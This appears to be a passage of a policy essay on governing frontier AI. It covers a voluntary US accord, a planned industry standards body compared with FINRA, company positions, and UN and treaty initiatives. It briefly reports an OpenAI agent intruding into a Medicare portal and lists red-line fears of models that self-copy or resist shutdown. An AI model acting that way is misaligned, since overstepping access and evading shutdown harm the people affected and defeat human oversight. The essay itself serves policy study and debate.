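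Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company therefore chooses who examines it and largely what they examine. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of consequences for companies that break the agreement, but did not say what they would be. In Bovens's terms, the forum is the company's own board. Independent directors can dismiss a chief executive, but their duties are to the company and its shareholders, and a hospital patient in Sydney has no claim on them.

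The administration has at least added dates. After meeting the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committee's review is softer, as the companies "will aim" to hold it by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The first test will be whether any auditor's findings become public, since the Accord does not require it.

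The Accord's main strength is its membership. Meta and xAI have each stayed out of at least one of the industry's other safety projects, but both accepted the Accord's outside audits along with the other members, perhaps because the terms are so light.

### The planned Standards Authority and the FINRA comparison

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more formal body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea dates to April, when Thomas (2026) proposed that AI companies regulate themselves under federal supervision, on the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Google adopted this structure in a June policy paper.

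On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal. Developers would fund a testing body with a majority of independent experts on its board. At first they would voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could offer it in the US market, whatever its country of origin. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded warmly, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Besides safety, they wanted predictability, because the shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 about a month earlier had shown the industry that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight.

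All these plans included government supervision. The White House reportedly drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays this account, which unnamed sources gave to The Information, a technology news outlet. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, the companies were going ahead "without government oversight" (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards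 Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they had wanted federal oversight at first.

The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have launched by early December.

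Two details of the plan deserve some suspicion. The first is that Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. The planners had not yet contacted some people on that list, and Barnes may be an excellent choice, but an evaluator is not fully independent of the body that accredits it if its head advises that body. The second is the reporting rule. According to Görgen, OpenAI published its own incident-reporting protocol in September with a list of incidents that omitted the Medicare intrusion, although it had notified the Australian government days before.

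FINRA is a useful benchmark because the companies chose it themselves. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses individuals and settles disputes. It can inspect, discipline and expel firms. The parts that the Standards Authority would copy are its industry funding and expertise.

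The rest of FINRA's power comes from the state. The SEC supervises it, reviews its rules and keeps authority over important decisions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. The government can approve or change those rules, and brokers cannot decline to join. Most leading AI developers already belong to a safety association, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Lawfare, it differs from a body like FINRA because it lacks authority based on a statute, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Standards Authority, as planned in September, would also lack all three. Austin doubts that it will get a supervisor, given the deadlock in Congress.

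Compulsory membership may matter most in practice. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public, whereas a developer could leave the Standards Authority and release its next model immediately. The companies would also have financial leverage. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so it can risk offending one of them, but the Standards Authority would probably depend on very large contributions from a handful of the companies it must judge.

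Adding a supervisor would not be simple. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, according to Fortune (2026). That may be why a stock market regulator would supervise AI safety tests, as Bloomberg reported in July, even though it has no obvious expertise in the subject. FINRA also has critics. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier article that attacked such bodies as opaque and unaccountable, with powers that belong in government.

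An investor who thinks a broker has cheated her can take the dispute to FINRA, but the reported plans for the Standards Authority also include no way for an injured person to complain. This matters to people outside the United States, such as Australians, who would have no more standing with the Authority than they had with OpenAI. By contrast, Meta lets users of its social networks appeal to an Oversight Board, and some AI companies have consulted the public about how models should behave.

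### What the companies ask of governments

The companies disagree about how much state power should back these arrangements. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five of them in early November. The table follows that comparison, except for OpenAI's entry on international action, which comes from TechCentral. "None listed" means the comparison gives no position and does not necessarily mean the company is opposed.

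| Company | Power to block a release | Audits | Whistleblower protection | International action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for a new agency, if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment | Required across the industry | Global standards; possible treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement |
| OpenAI | No position; a stronger CAISI would test models | Independent audits in every state law | Required across the industry | A US-led international forum |
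| Google | No; developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Annual, at first on whether a company followed its own process | None listed | None listed |
| Microsoft (2023 paper) | Yes, through licences for models and data centres | Outside testing as part of licensing | None listed | None listed |
| Meta | No; it rejects review before release | None listed | None listed | None listed |

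Google's answer on audits has a weakness, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own process will pass one that faithfully follows a poor process. Anthropic's proposal to assign auditors at random addresses a different weakness, which is that an auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

Some of the support for regulation among AI companies is surely sincere, and Amodei complains that his own support gets Anthropic accused of trying to capture the regulators. But rigorous tests favour firms that can afford them. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the Standards Authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, which anyone can download and run.

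Meta bases its dissent on that fear and goes further, treating wide access to AI as itself the check. In his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls for a "balance of power that favors individuals" and wants advanced AI to spread quickly. The argument is that whoever decides which models the public may use, whether a government agency or a committee of three companies, holds extraordinary power, and that people with capable AI of their own can compete with large institutions or defend themselves against them. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, also argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers.

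The argument is strong against the other plans in this section, which would leave a small group in charge and depend on its good behavior. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense shows how an administration with the power to block models might use it against a company it disliked. An open model can also help people in countries that no American company wants to serve.

It works less well as a check on harm to third parties. If everyone in the world had OpenAI's agents, Medicare's portal would have faced more potential intruders, and no developer can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Having the same software also would not make individuals equal to states and large companies, which can run vastly more copies of it. Meta's case is also partly about keeping America ahead. Zuckerberg warns that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States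 its lead, and he offers the government partly trained models and technical staff while training is under way. People in other countries would gain little from an arrangement that protects America's lead and gives its government early access to models.

Meta signed the Accord, and Zuckerberg praised its "multiple layers of audits and reviews". He objects to letting anyone else block a release, but apparently not to audits that lack that power.

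### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

How far a company's promise can be trusted depends on whether the company keeps it under commercial pressure. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a clear example. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to hold models back until safety measures were adequate, and made safety roadmaps and risk reports central. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

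The risk reports that replaced Anthropic's promise are useful. As thezvi notes with approval, reports from Anthropic and other developers often contain facts that embarrass the companies and alarm the reader, although a less honest company could easily write a report that revealed little. But the reports only inform people about dangers and don't oblige Anthropic to stop because of them, as the old promise did.

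Anthropic argues that one firm's restraint achieves little while its competitors go on. This is a serious argument, because if the most careful company stops, less careful ones may reach dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic has always justified its existence on roughly those grounds. But it already had competitors when it made the promise. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue, and the new exception applies in that situation. Nobody outside the company had the right to object to the change, though employees who had joined because of the old policy could resign and customers could leave.

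Companies do sometimes keep promises that hurt their business. Two days after the new policy took effect, Amodei refused the Department of Defense's terms, and Anthropic suffered for it. Shortly after its shares began trading on the stock market, the company delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can estimate how much it will lose. The old promise set no limit on how long a pause could last, and a pause of several months could have erased the company's entire lead.

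A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of this pressure, which is why Amodei now wants Congress to mandate the wait of 60 to 90 days. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, although the White House may resist such a law. Even if it passes, Zhipu and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer approaching the frontier, could train their models in China without waiting.

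## The case for international institutions

Each government controls what happens on its own territory, but a model trained in one country can do damage in any other. American law cannot make Zhipu wait, and Australian law could hardly have made Altman testify. Supporters of international institutions conclude that states need a shared body to set limits, check that everyone follows them and call governments together when someone does not.

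Fear of falling behind adds to the case. Suppose two states both think that slower development would be safer. If either expects the other to race ahead, it has little reason to slow its own developers, since it would lose ground and face much the same danger. How far an international institution could help depends on what the two states want most. If both would rather slow down together than race alone, they mainly need to know what the other is doing, and inspectors could tell them. But a state that would most like to be the only one racing will cheat when it can, so the institution must also be able to impose penalties strong enough to deter cheating.

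Advocates tend to assume that states would prefer to slow down together. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. That seems right for an engineered pandemic, which would kill people on both sides, but it is less obvious that rivals share an interest in slowing down AI that could win a war.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

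In August 2025 a single UN General Assembly resolution set up two bodies, one that gathers evidence and one that holds meetings. The Assembly was acting on a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, chose the candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite an American objection. Members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution that created the panel asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel summarizes what scientists know and leaves decisions to states.

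The panel presented its first annual report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Days earlier, it had warned that the evidence governments need for sound rules might arrive too late to use (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Its first thematic brief followed on 21 September. Guterres then encouraged experts from frontier labs and safety institutes to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*). The panel has no right to see a company's models or records, so he could only encourage them.

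The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Sources disagree about how many people came. On the opening day, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia cited more than 4,000 participants, 170 countries and over 1,500 written submissions (Donmez, 2026). The co-chairs' later summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The largest figures may include people who registered but did not attend, and the co-chairs' summary is probably the safest source.

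Governments had two hours of the first morning's plenary and all other participants had one, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Three legal scholars read the governments' statements for EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) and found a split over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, never mentioned rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Japan nor Türkiye mentioned human rights. Governments repeatedly raised access to AI technology, and the scholars think this is the subject on which the Dialogue could produce commitments.

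Some prominent speakers from outside government began with harm that people already suffer. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, built her address on real cases, according to a United Nations transcript. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Stokel-Walker that the Dialogue had raised the alarm about AI's humanitarian risks. These concerns can conflict with governments' priorities. A health ministry that wants an AI system quickly and cheaply has a reason not to insist on safeguards that would delay it, even if its patients would want them.

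The Dialogue could not decide anything. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September with four areas of "emerging convergence". One is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks, and another is that unequal access to computing power and skills persists. Few governments would dispute either. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes this to the inclusion of every state, which gives the process its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should work towards "common understandings", which would still not be binding.

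The Dialogue also covers only civilian AI, which excludes the autonomous weapons over which Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed. It is hardly a forum in Bovens's sense, because no company or state has to explain its conduct there. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), an earlier paper from the Center on International Cooperation, proposed a more substantial process in which governments would negotiate a single framework agreement with annexes, including a common way to evaluate frontier models. Diplomats have used this form for environmental treaties because states can accept the general framework early and argue about the annexes later.

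### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states and is separate from the EU. States outside Europe may join the convention, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among those that signed on the first day. But signatories are bound by its rules only if they also ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

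A state that ratifies must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For every other company, Article 3 lets the state either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" and describe them in a declaration, which it may later amend. A government could therefore accept strict duties for its own ministries and leave a frontier developer under much lighter ones.

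The convention also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lot would depend on that condition in a case like the Medicare breach, where lawyers could argue for a long time about whether OpenAI's internal agent had interfered with anyone's rights.

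The convention offers more than the UN bodies do on complaints, though. States that join must give people an effective way to complain to a national authority when an AI system may have violated their human rights, which amounts to standing at the national level. But nobody can complain to the international body that follows up on the convention, a conference of governments that relies on each state's reports about itself.

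### The call by Finland and Norway

The events of the summer, especially the attack on Hugging Face, prompted national leaders to take up the issue. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal less than a page long, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By mid-October, leaders from more than 30 countries had signed.

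They ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They want governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also say UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

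The call's wording is cautious. It uses "mandatory" in its request to companies but not in its request to governments, although only governments can pass laws. The signatories created no agency and named no threshold, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate both. Shared incident reporting also requires more of the signatories than it may seem. When the call came out with Albanese's name on it, his office had already known about the Medicare breach for two days, and he didn't tell the public until three days after the call.

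AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the whole approach is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carry on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the US to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison. The Medicare case supports him up to a point, since Australian police had not opened an investigation. But his proposal relies on the American and European authorities, so people in Kenya or Australia would still depend on foreign prosecutors.

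On 9 November some of the same governments brought in companies. Six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody had explained how the promises would be enforced. Four groups outside government and industry also signed, including the AI safety organizations LawZero and SaferAI, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Their participation makes the Paris Call one of the few transnational arrangements of that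 autumn, but signing does not entitle them to an answer if a company breaks its promises.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham joined a call on AI with Emmanuel Macron, the French president, on the day of the Paris signing, but Britain was not one of the six states that signed. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that he was promoting his own plan for the G20. The plan, called the Manchester Compact, would turn his four principles on human control, disclosure, independent checks and public benefit into an agreement at the leaders' summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to 27 and 28 November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the AI Security Institute was to publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 met in Miami.

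Burnham's precedent is the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas* (2026), in Spanish, reports that he told the UN the G20 had formed small working groups then, and that the method "worked" because it produced principles for each country to implement. The comparison is helpful but makes the plan look stronger than it is. In 2009 the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, whose standards are not legally binding. They matter because national regulators, which already license and inspect banks, write them into their rules. Few countries have a regulator with similar powers over frontier developers, so most do not yet have an authority that could apply the Compact's principles in the same way.

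The British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), while MPs press for stronger oversight at home. A country that legislates early may have to change its rules to match everyone else's, but waiting means that one reluctant G20 member could delay British safeguards as well as global ones. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to an agreement.

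The institute whose advice Burnham relies on sees more urgency. In a letter published on 30 November, it wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it said it was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit.

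### Red lines and a Chinese proposal

The red lines campaign asks for outright prohibitions. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have endorsed it. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited AI behaviors and uses, backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". Their examples include letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, releasing a model that can copy itself without permission, and building one that people cannot shut down. The campaign does not insist on any particular prohibition and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

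It is more specific about enforcement than the governments are. A treaty would harmonize the rules, so that companies could not move to a country with laxer ones. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An impartial technical body would check that systems from any company or country comply.

The organizers' timetable was more modest than their headline. By the end of 2026 they hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers opening them. Either would begin work on a treaty, but an agreement with enforcement would still be some way off. In early December the closest anyone had come was the Finnish and Norwegian call, whose signatories had asked only for states to explore an institution. The campaign has had some success in narrowing the subject. The same dangers came up in all six workshops, held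 across five countries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. He said it would help countries cooperate and keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies. The plan did not include inspectors or limits on frontier models. The organization may still attract members, because governments in Geneva often raised access to technology and seldom discussed where to deal with threats to peace and security.

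### An agency with inspectors

Støre and the red lines campaigners both take the IAEA as their model. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then visit the sites, measure the material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declaration. If the two do not match, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

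An equivalent for AI would probably begin with the large data centres where companies train frontier models. Governments would declare these centres, and inspectors would count the chips, examine records of training runs and test the finished models. If a model crossed an agreed threshold, the agency would summon its members to a meeting. The Finnish and Norwegian call includes no further step, such as a penalty, after that meeting.

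Nuclear inspection has a serious flaw as a model for overseeing AI. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes accept inspections only voluntarily, so inspectors spend most of their effort on countries without the bomb. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries such as Finland but let the United States and China decide what to show it. AI models are also harder to control than enriched uranium, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it onto a few disks, whereas enriching uranium takes a large plant. Inspections can fail even with uranium. Before 1991, Iraq's government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere while inspectors visited its declared sites.

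The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better guide. Its inspectors visit private factories as well as state arsenals, and the United States and Russia accepted the same duty to destroy their stocks as everyone else. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the convention has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, though that total leaves out any stocks that states didn't declare. Still, it shows that states can let foreign inspectors into commercial plants without giving away every trade secret, which is one of AI companies' stated fears.

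### A network of national institutes

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, accepts most of the Finnish and Norwegian call but doubts its proposal for a new institution. He thinks the main problem is that too few people outside the companies can understand and test a frontier model. He would build that ability in many countries and then connect it.

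His model is the internet, which no single organization runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, five regional registries hand out the numbers that identify machines, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was chaotic. An American coordination centre followed, but it never became a world authority. Companies, universities and governments set up their own response teams, which in 1990 formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to share information across borders.

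For AI, Komaitis would give this role to the institutes that test models for governments. They would need common methods, secure ways to share sensitive findings, accreditation, and controlled access to models. Test results from London should be comparable with those from Nairobi, and when one country finds a weakness, the others should learn of it. He also expects institutes in different places to notice different problems. A researcher in Nairobi might find that a model fails in a local language that an evaluator in California would probably never check. The aim is that "no single actor controls the knowledge needed to govern AI".

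An early example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States set up in November 2024. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a reflection of long-term priorities.

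The table sets the existing bodies beside the proposals.

| Arrangement | Members | Task | Binding force | Verification | Standing for individuals or civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assess the evidence | None | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN states, with other participants | Discuss and compare policies | None | None | None; they may speak and send submissions |
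| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty, with a choice of measures for private companies | States report on themselves | Complaints to a national authority |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Over 40 heads of state, UN leaders and executives | Widen access and build trust | None | None | None, and no civil society members at its launch |
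| Finland and Norway's call | Leaders from more than 30 countries | Testing, shared standards, possible new institution | None | The new institution would "enable" it | None |
| Paris Call | Six states, ten companies, four other groups | Testing, early warning, shutdown | Voluntary | Some independent testing | None; groups may sign |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | G20 members | Agree four principles and technical standards | Political, unless states pass laws | Independent experts check developers | None announced |
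| Red lines treaty (proposed) | States that join | Prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours | Treaty and national law | International technical body | Not specified |
| China's cooperation organization (as proposed in 2025) | States that join | Cooperation and wider access | Not specified | None announced | None announced |
| Agency on the IAEA model (proposed) | States that join | Inspect and report violations | Treaty | Inspectors | None in the nuclear original |
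| Network of national institutes | Ten members in December 2025 | Share methods and compare tests | None | Tests of models that companies provide | None |

### How the agency and the network compare

The network of institutes can act faster than a global body. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", and Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, said much the same of binding global rules. Institutes can cooperate without waiting for either. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* describes a partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 to share sensitive reports and work on compatible standards. A month later, Britain and Norway agreed to link their testing bodies and look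 for ways their two diplomatic initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Both texts are full of promises to "explore", however, and it is easier to agree quickly when the commitments are small.

Faster communication would also have achieved little in the Medicare case. A directory of response teams might have prevented the one-day delay while OpenAI's warning sat in a public inbox, but only a duty to report could have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI sent it.

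Whether expertise is better held centrally or locally depends on the country. Komaitis is right that local knowledge matters and that a ministry which cannot judge a test must trust whoever ran it. But people who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce, and companies can outbid most governments for them. A central agency could pool these experts for countries that would never have an institute of their own. The existing network does not yet look much like the one he describes. In December 2025, Kenya was its only African member, and neither India, where he imagines another centre, nor any Latin American state was a member.

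Either design could fall under the influence of the people it is meant to check. Stokel-Walker's account of the ITU shows how this can happen to a central body without anyone breaking a rule, because those who take part write the tests. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's effort to build a common testing system for AI models, and the ITU's new group on robots and other physical AI also has Chinese leadership. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group, complained from the stage that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas the Chinese had planned and organized themselves. In a network, the risk is that an institute answers to a government that is trying to attract AI companies or protect its own. Other institutes could expose a lenient result by repeating the test, provided they can get access to the model.

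That proviso is the network's weak point. All ten institutes need the same models from the same few companies, so they could all fail at once, as a central agency can if a large funder withdraws or a powerful member blocks its decisions. When Anthropic withheld its latest model in September from Britain's institute, the best known of the ten, the government could do little. The internet's response teams rarely had this difficulty, since they defended networks whose owners wanted their help and already held much of the evidence. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. Middle powers could reduce their dependence by building frontier models together, as researchers at Uppsala University (2026) propose, but a law making access a condition of selling in their markets would take less time.

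The two designs therefore compete less than the title of Komaitis's essay implies. Institutes can do the testing, probably better than a new UN agency would in its first years, but they cannot compel companies to give them access. National laws can require that access within each market. If many governments wanted the same access on the same terms, they would need some kind of agreement, though not necessarily a large international organization.

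### Who gets a seat

Most of these plans give the power to judge to governments or experts they appoint. The AI for Good Global Commission, the UN body that has drawn the sharpest complaint, also includes companies. It began work shortly after the Dialogue in July 2026 under the Rwandan president, Paul Kagame, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff, and the head of the ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. Its members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. It had no members from civil society or universities.

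An open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed it, argued that local organizations are the first to hear from people harmed by AI, often because they work with groups that officials seldom meet. A commission of presidents and chief executives will therefore learn late about failures that harm refugees or children. Coppi complained that attendees at the summit around the commission had spent a week listening to "what the industry say 'good' means", and Access Now called a rival meeting for the following week.

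Stokel-Walker reports no direct answer to the letter. The commission's stated purpose is a partial answer, because it is meant to widen access to AI and build trust, and it cannot make rules for anyone. The UN modelled it on a Broadband Commission that has encouraged companies and governments to extend internet access since 2010, and it makes sense to invite people who own networks to do that kind of work. But the precedent is discouraging even when judged by that goal, because about a quarter of the world's population was still offline after 15 years. A body without formal powers can also still shape what governments regard as normal, which is presumably why the executives agreed to join.

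The organizers of the Dialogue make a better case for their own event. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador pointed to "an open and participatory process", with six months of consultations beforehand, according to IT-Online (2026). The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the event as the first time that every country has had a seat at the table. Small states have certainly gained something, because choosing co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia moved the discussion away from the usual Western governments, as Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues.

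Giving a country a seat does not give everyone living there a say. An asylum seeker whom an AI system wrongly judged to be lying could have sent one of the 1,500 submissions, but nobody had to reply. If the government that rejected him spoke in Geneva, it spoke for its voters, who do not include him. Adding charities and rights groups to the commission would help him, but it would also raise the question of who chose them to speak for everyone else.

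## The case for giving citizens chosen by lot a formal say

When speakers are chosen by lot, no government, funder or campaign picks them. A citizens' assembly is a group drawn by lot to mirror a population. Its members study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Supporters want these assemblies to have a formal role in decisions about AI, beyond the chance to comment that anyone had in Geneva.

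The case starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Sam Altman provided an example in October 2026 when he explained how OpenAI's approach to safety differs from Anthropic's. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin, who quotes him, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Engineers can estimate how likely the bad things are, but they have no special authority to decide how many of them other people should accept.

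The principle is difficult to apply, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), because whom a decision affects depends on its outcome. Suppose OpenAI must decide whether to let its agents collect data from foreign government websites. Australians would be affected if the answer were yes but hardly at all if it were no, so one would need to know the outcome before knowing who was entitled to vote. Goodin's solution was to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome. He recognized that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, and considered more practical substitutes, such as making a country compensate the outsiders its decisions harm.

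A few frontier AI models reach most of the world, so giving almost everyone a say in decisions about them is less absurd than it would be for a town's parking rules. But the stakes are unequal, and with equal votes, a translator who loses her living to an AI system would count the same as someone who barely notices it.

### Why a lottery

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) lists Swiss *Landsgemeinden*, Indian *gram sabhas* and East African *barazas* among the world's traditions of public participation. A village can invite everyone to such a meeting, but eight billion people can't discuss anything together. A lottery keeps some of the equality of an open meeting, because everyone has the same small chance of a seat. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* adds that choosing people by lot rotates the responsibility, which prevents a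 permanent class of decision-makers from forming.

Elections also select a few people to act for many, but candidates need money and usually a party, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warns that entrenched political and economic interests have too much influence over them. Lobbying favors those who can pay for it. Open consultations mostly attract people with free time, a strong opinion or an employer who wants a submission written. The Centre also finds that online participation often fails when organizers care more about numbers than about real discussion.

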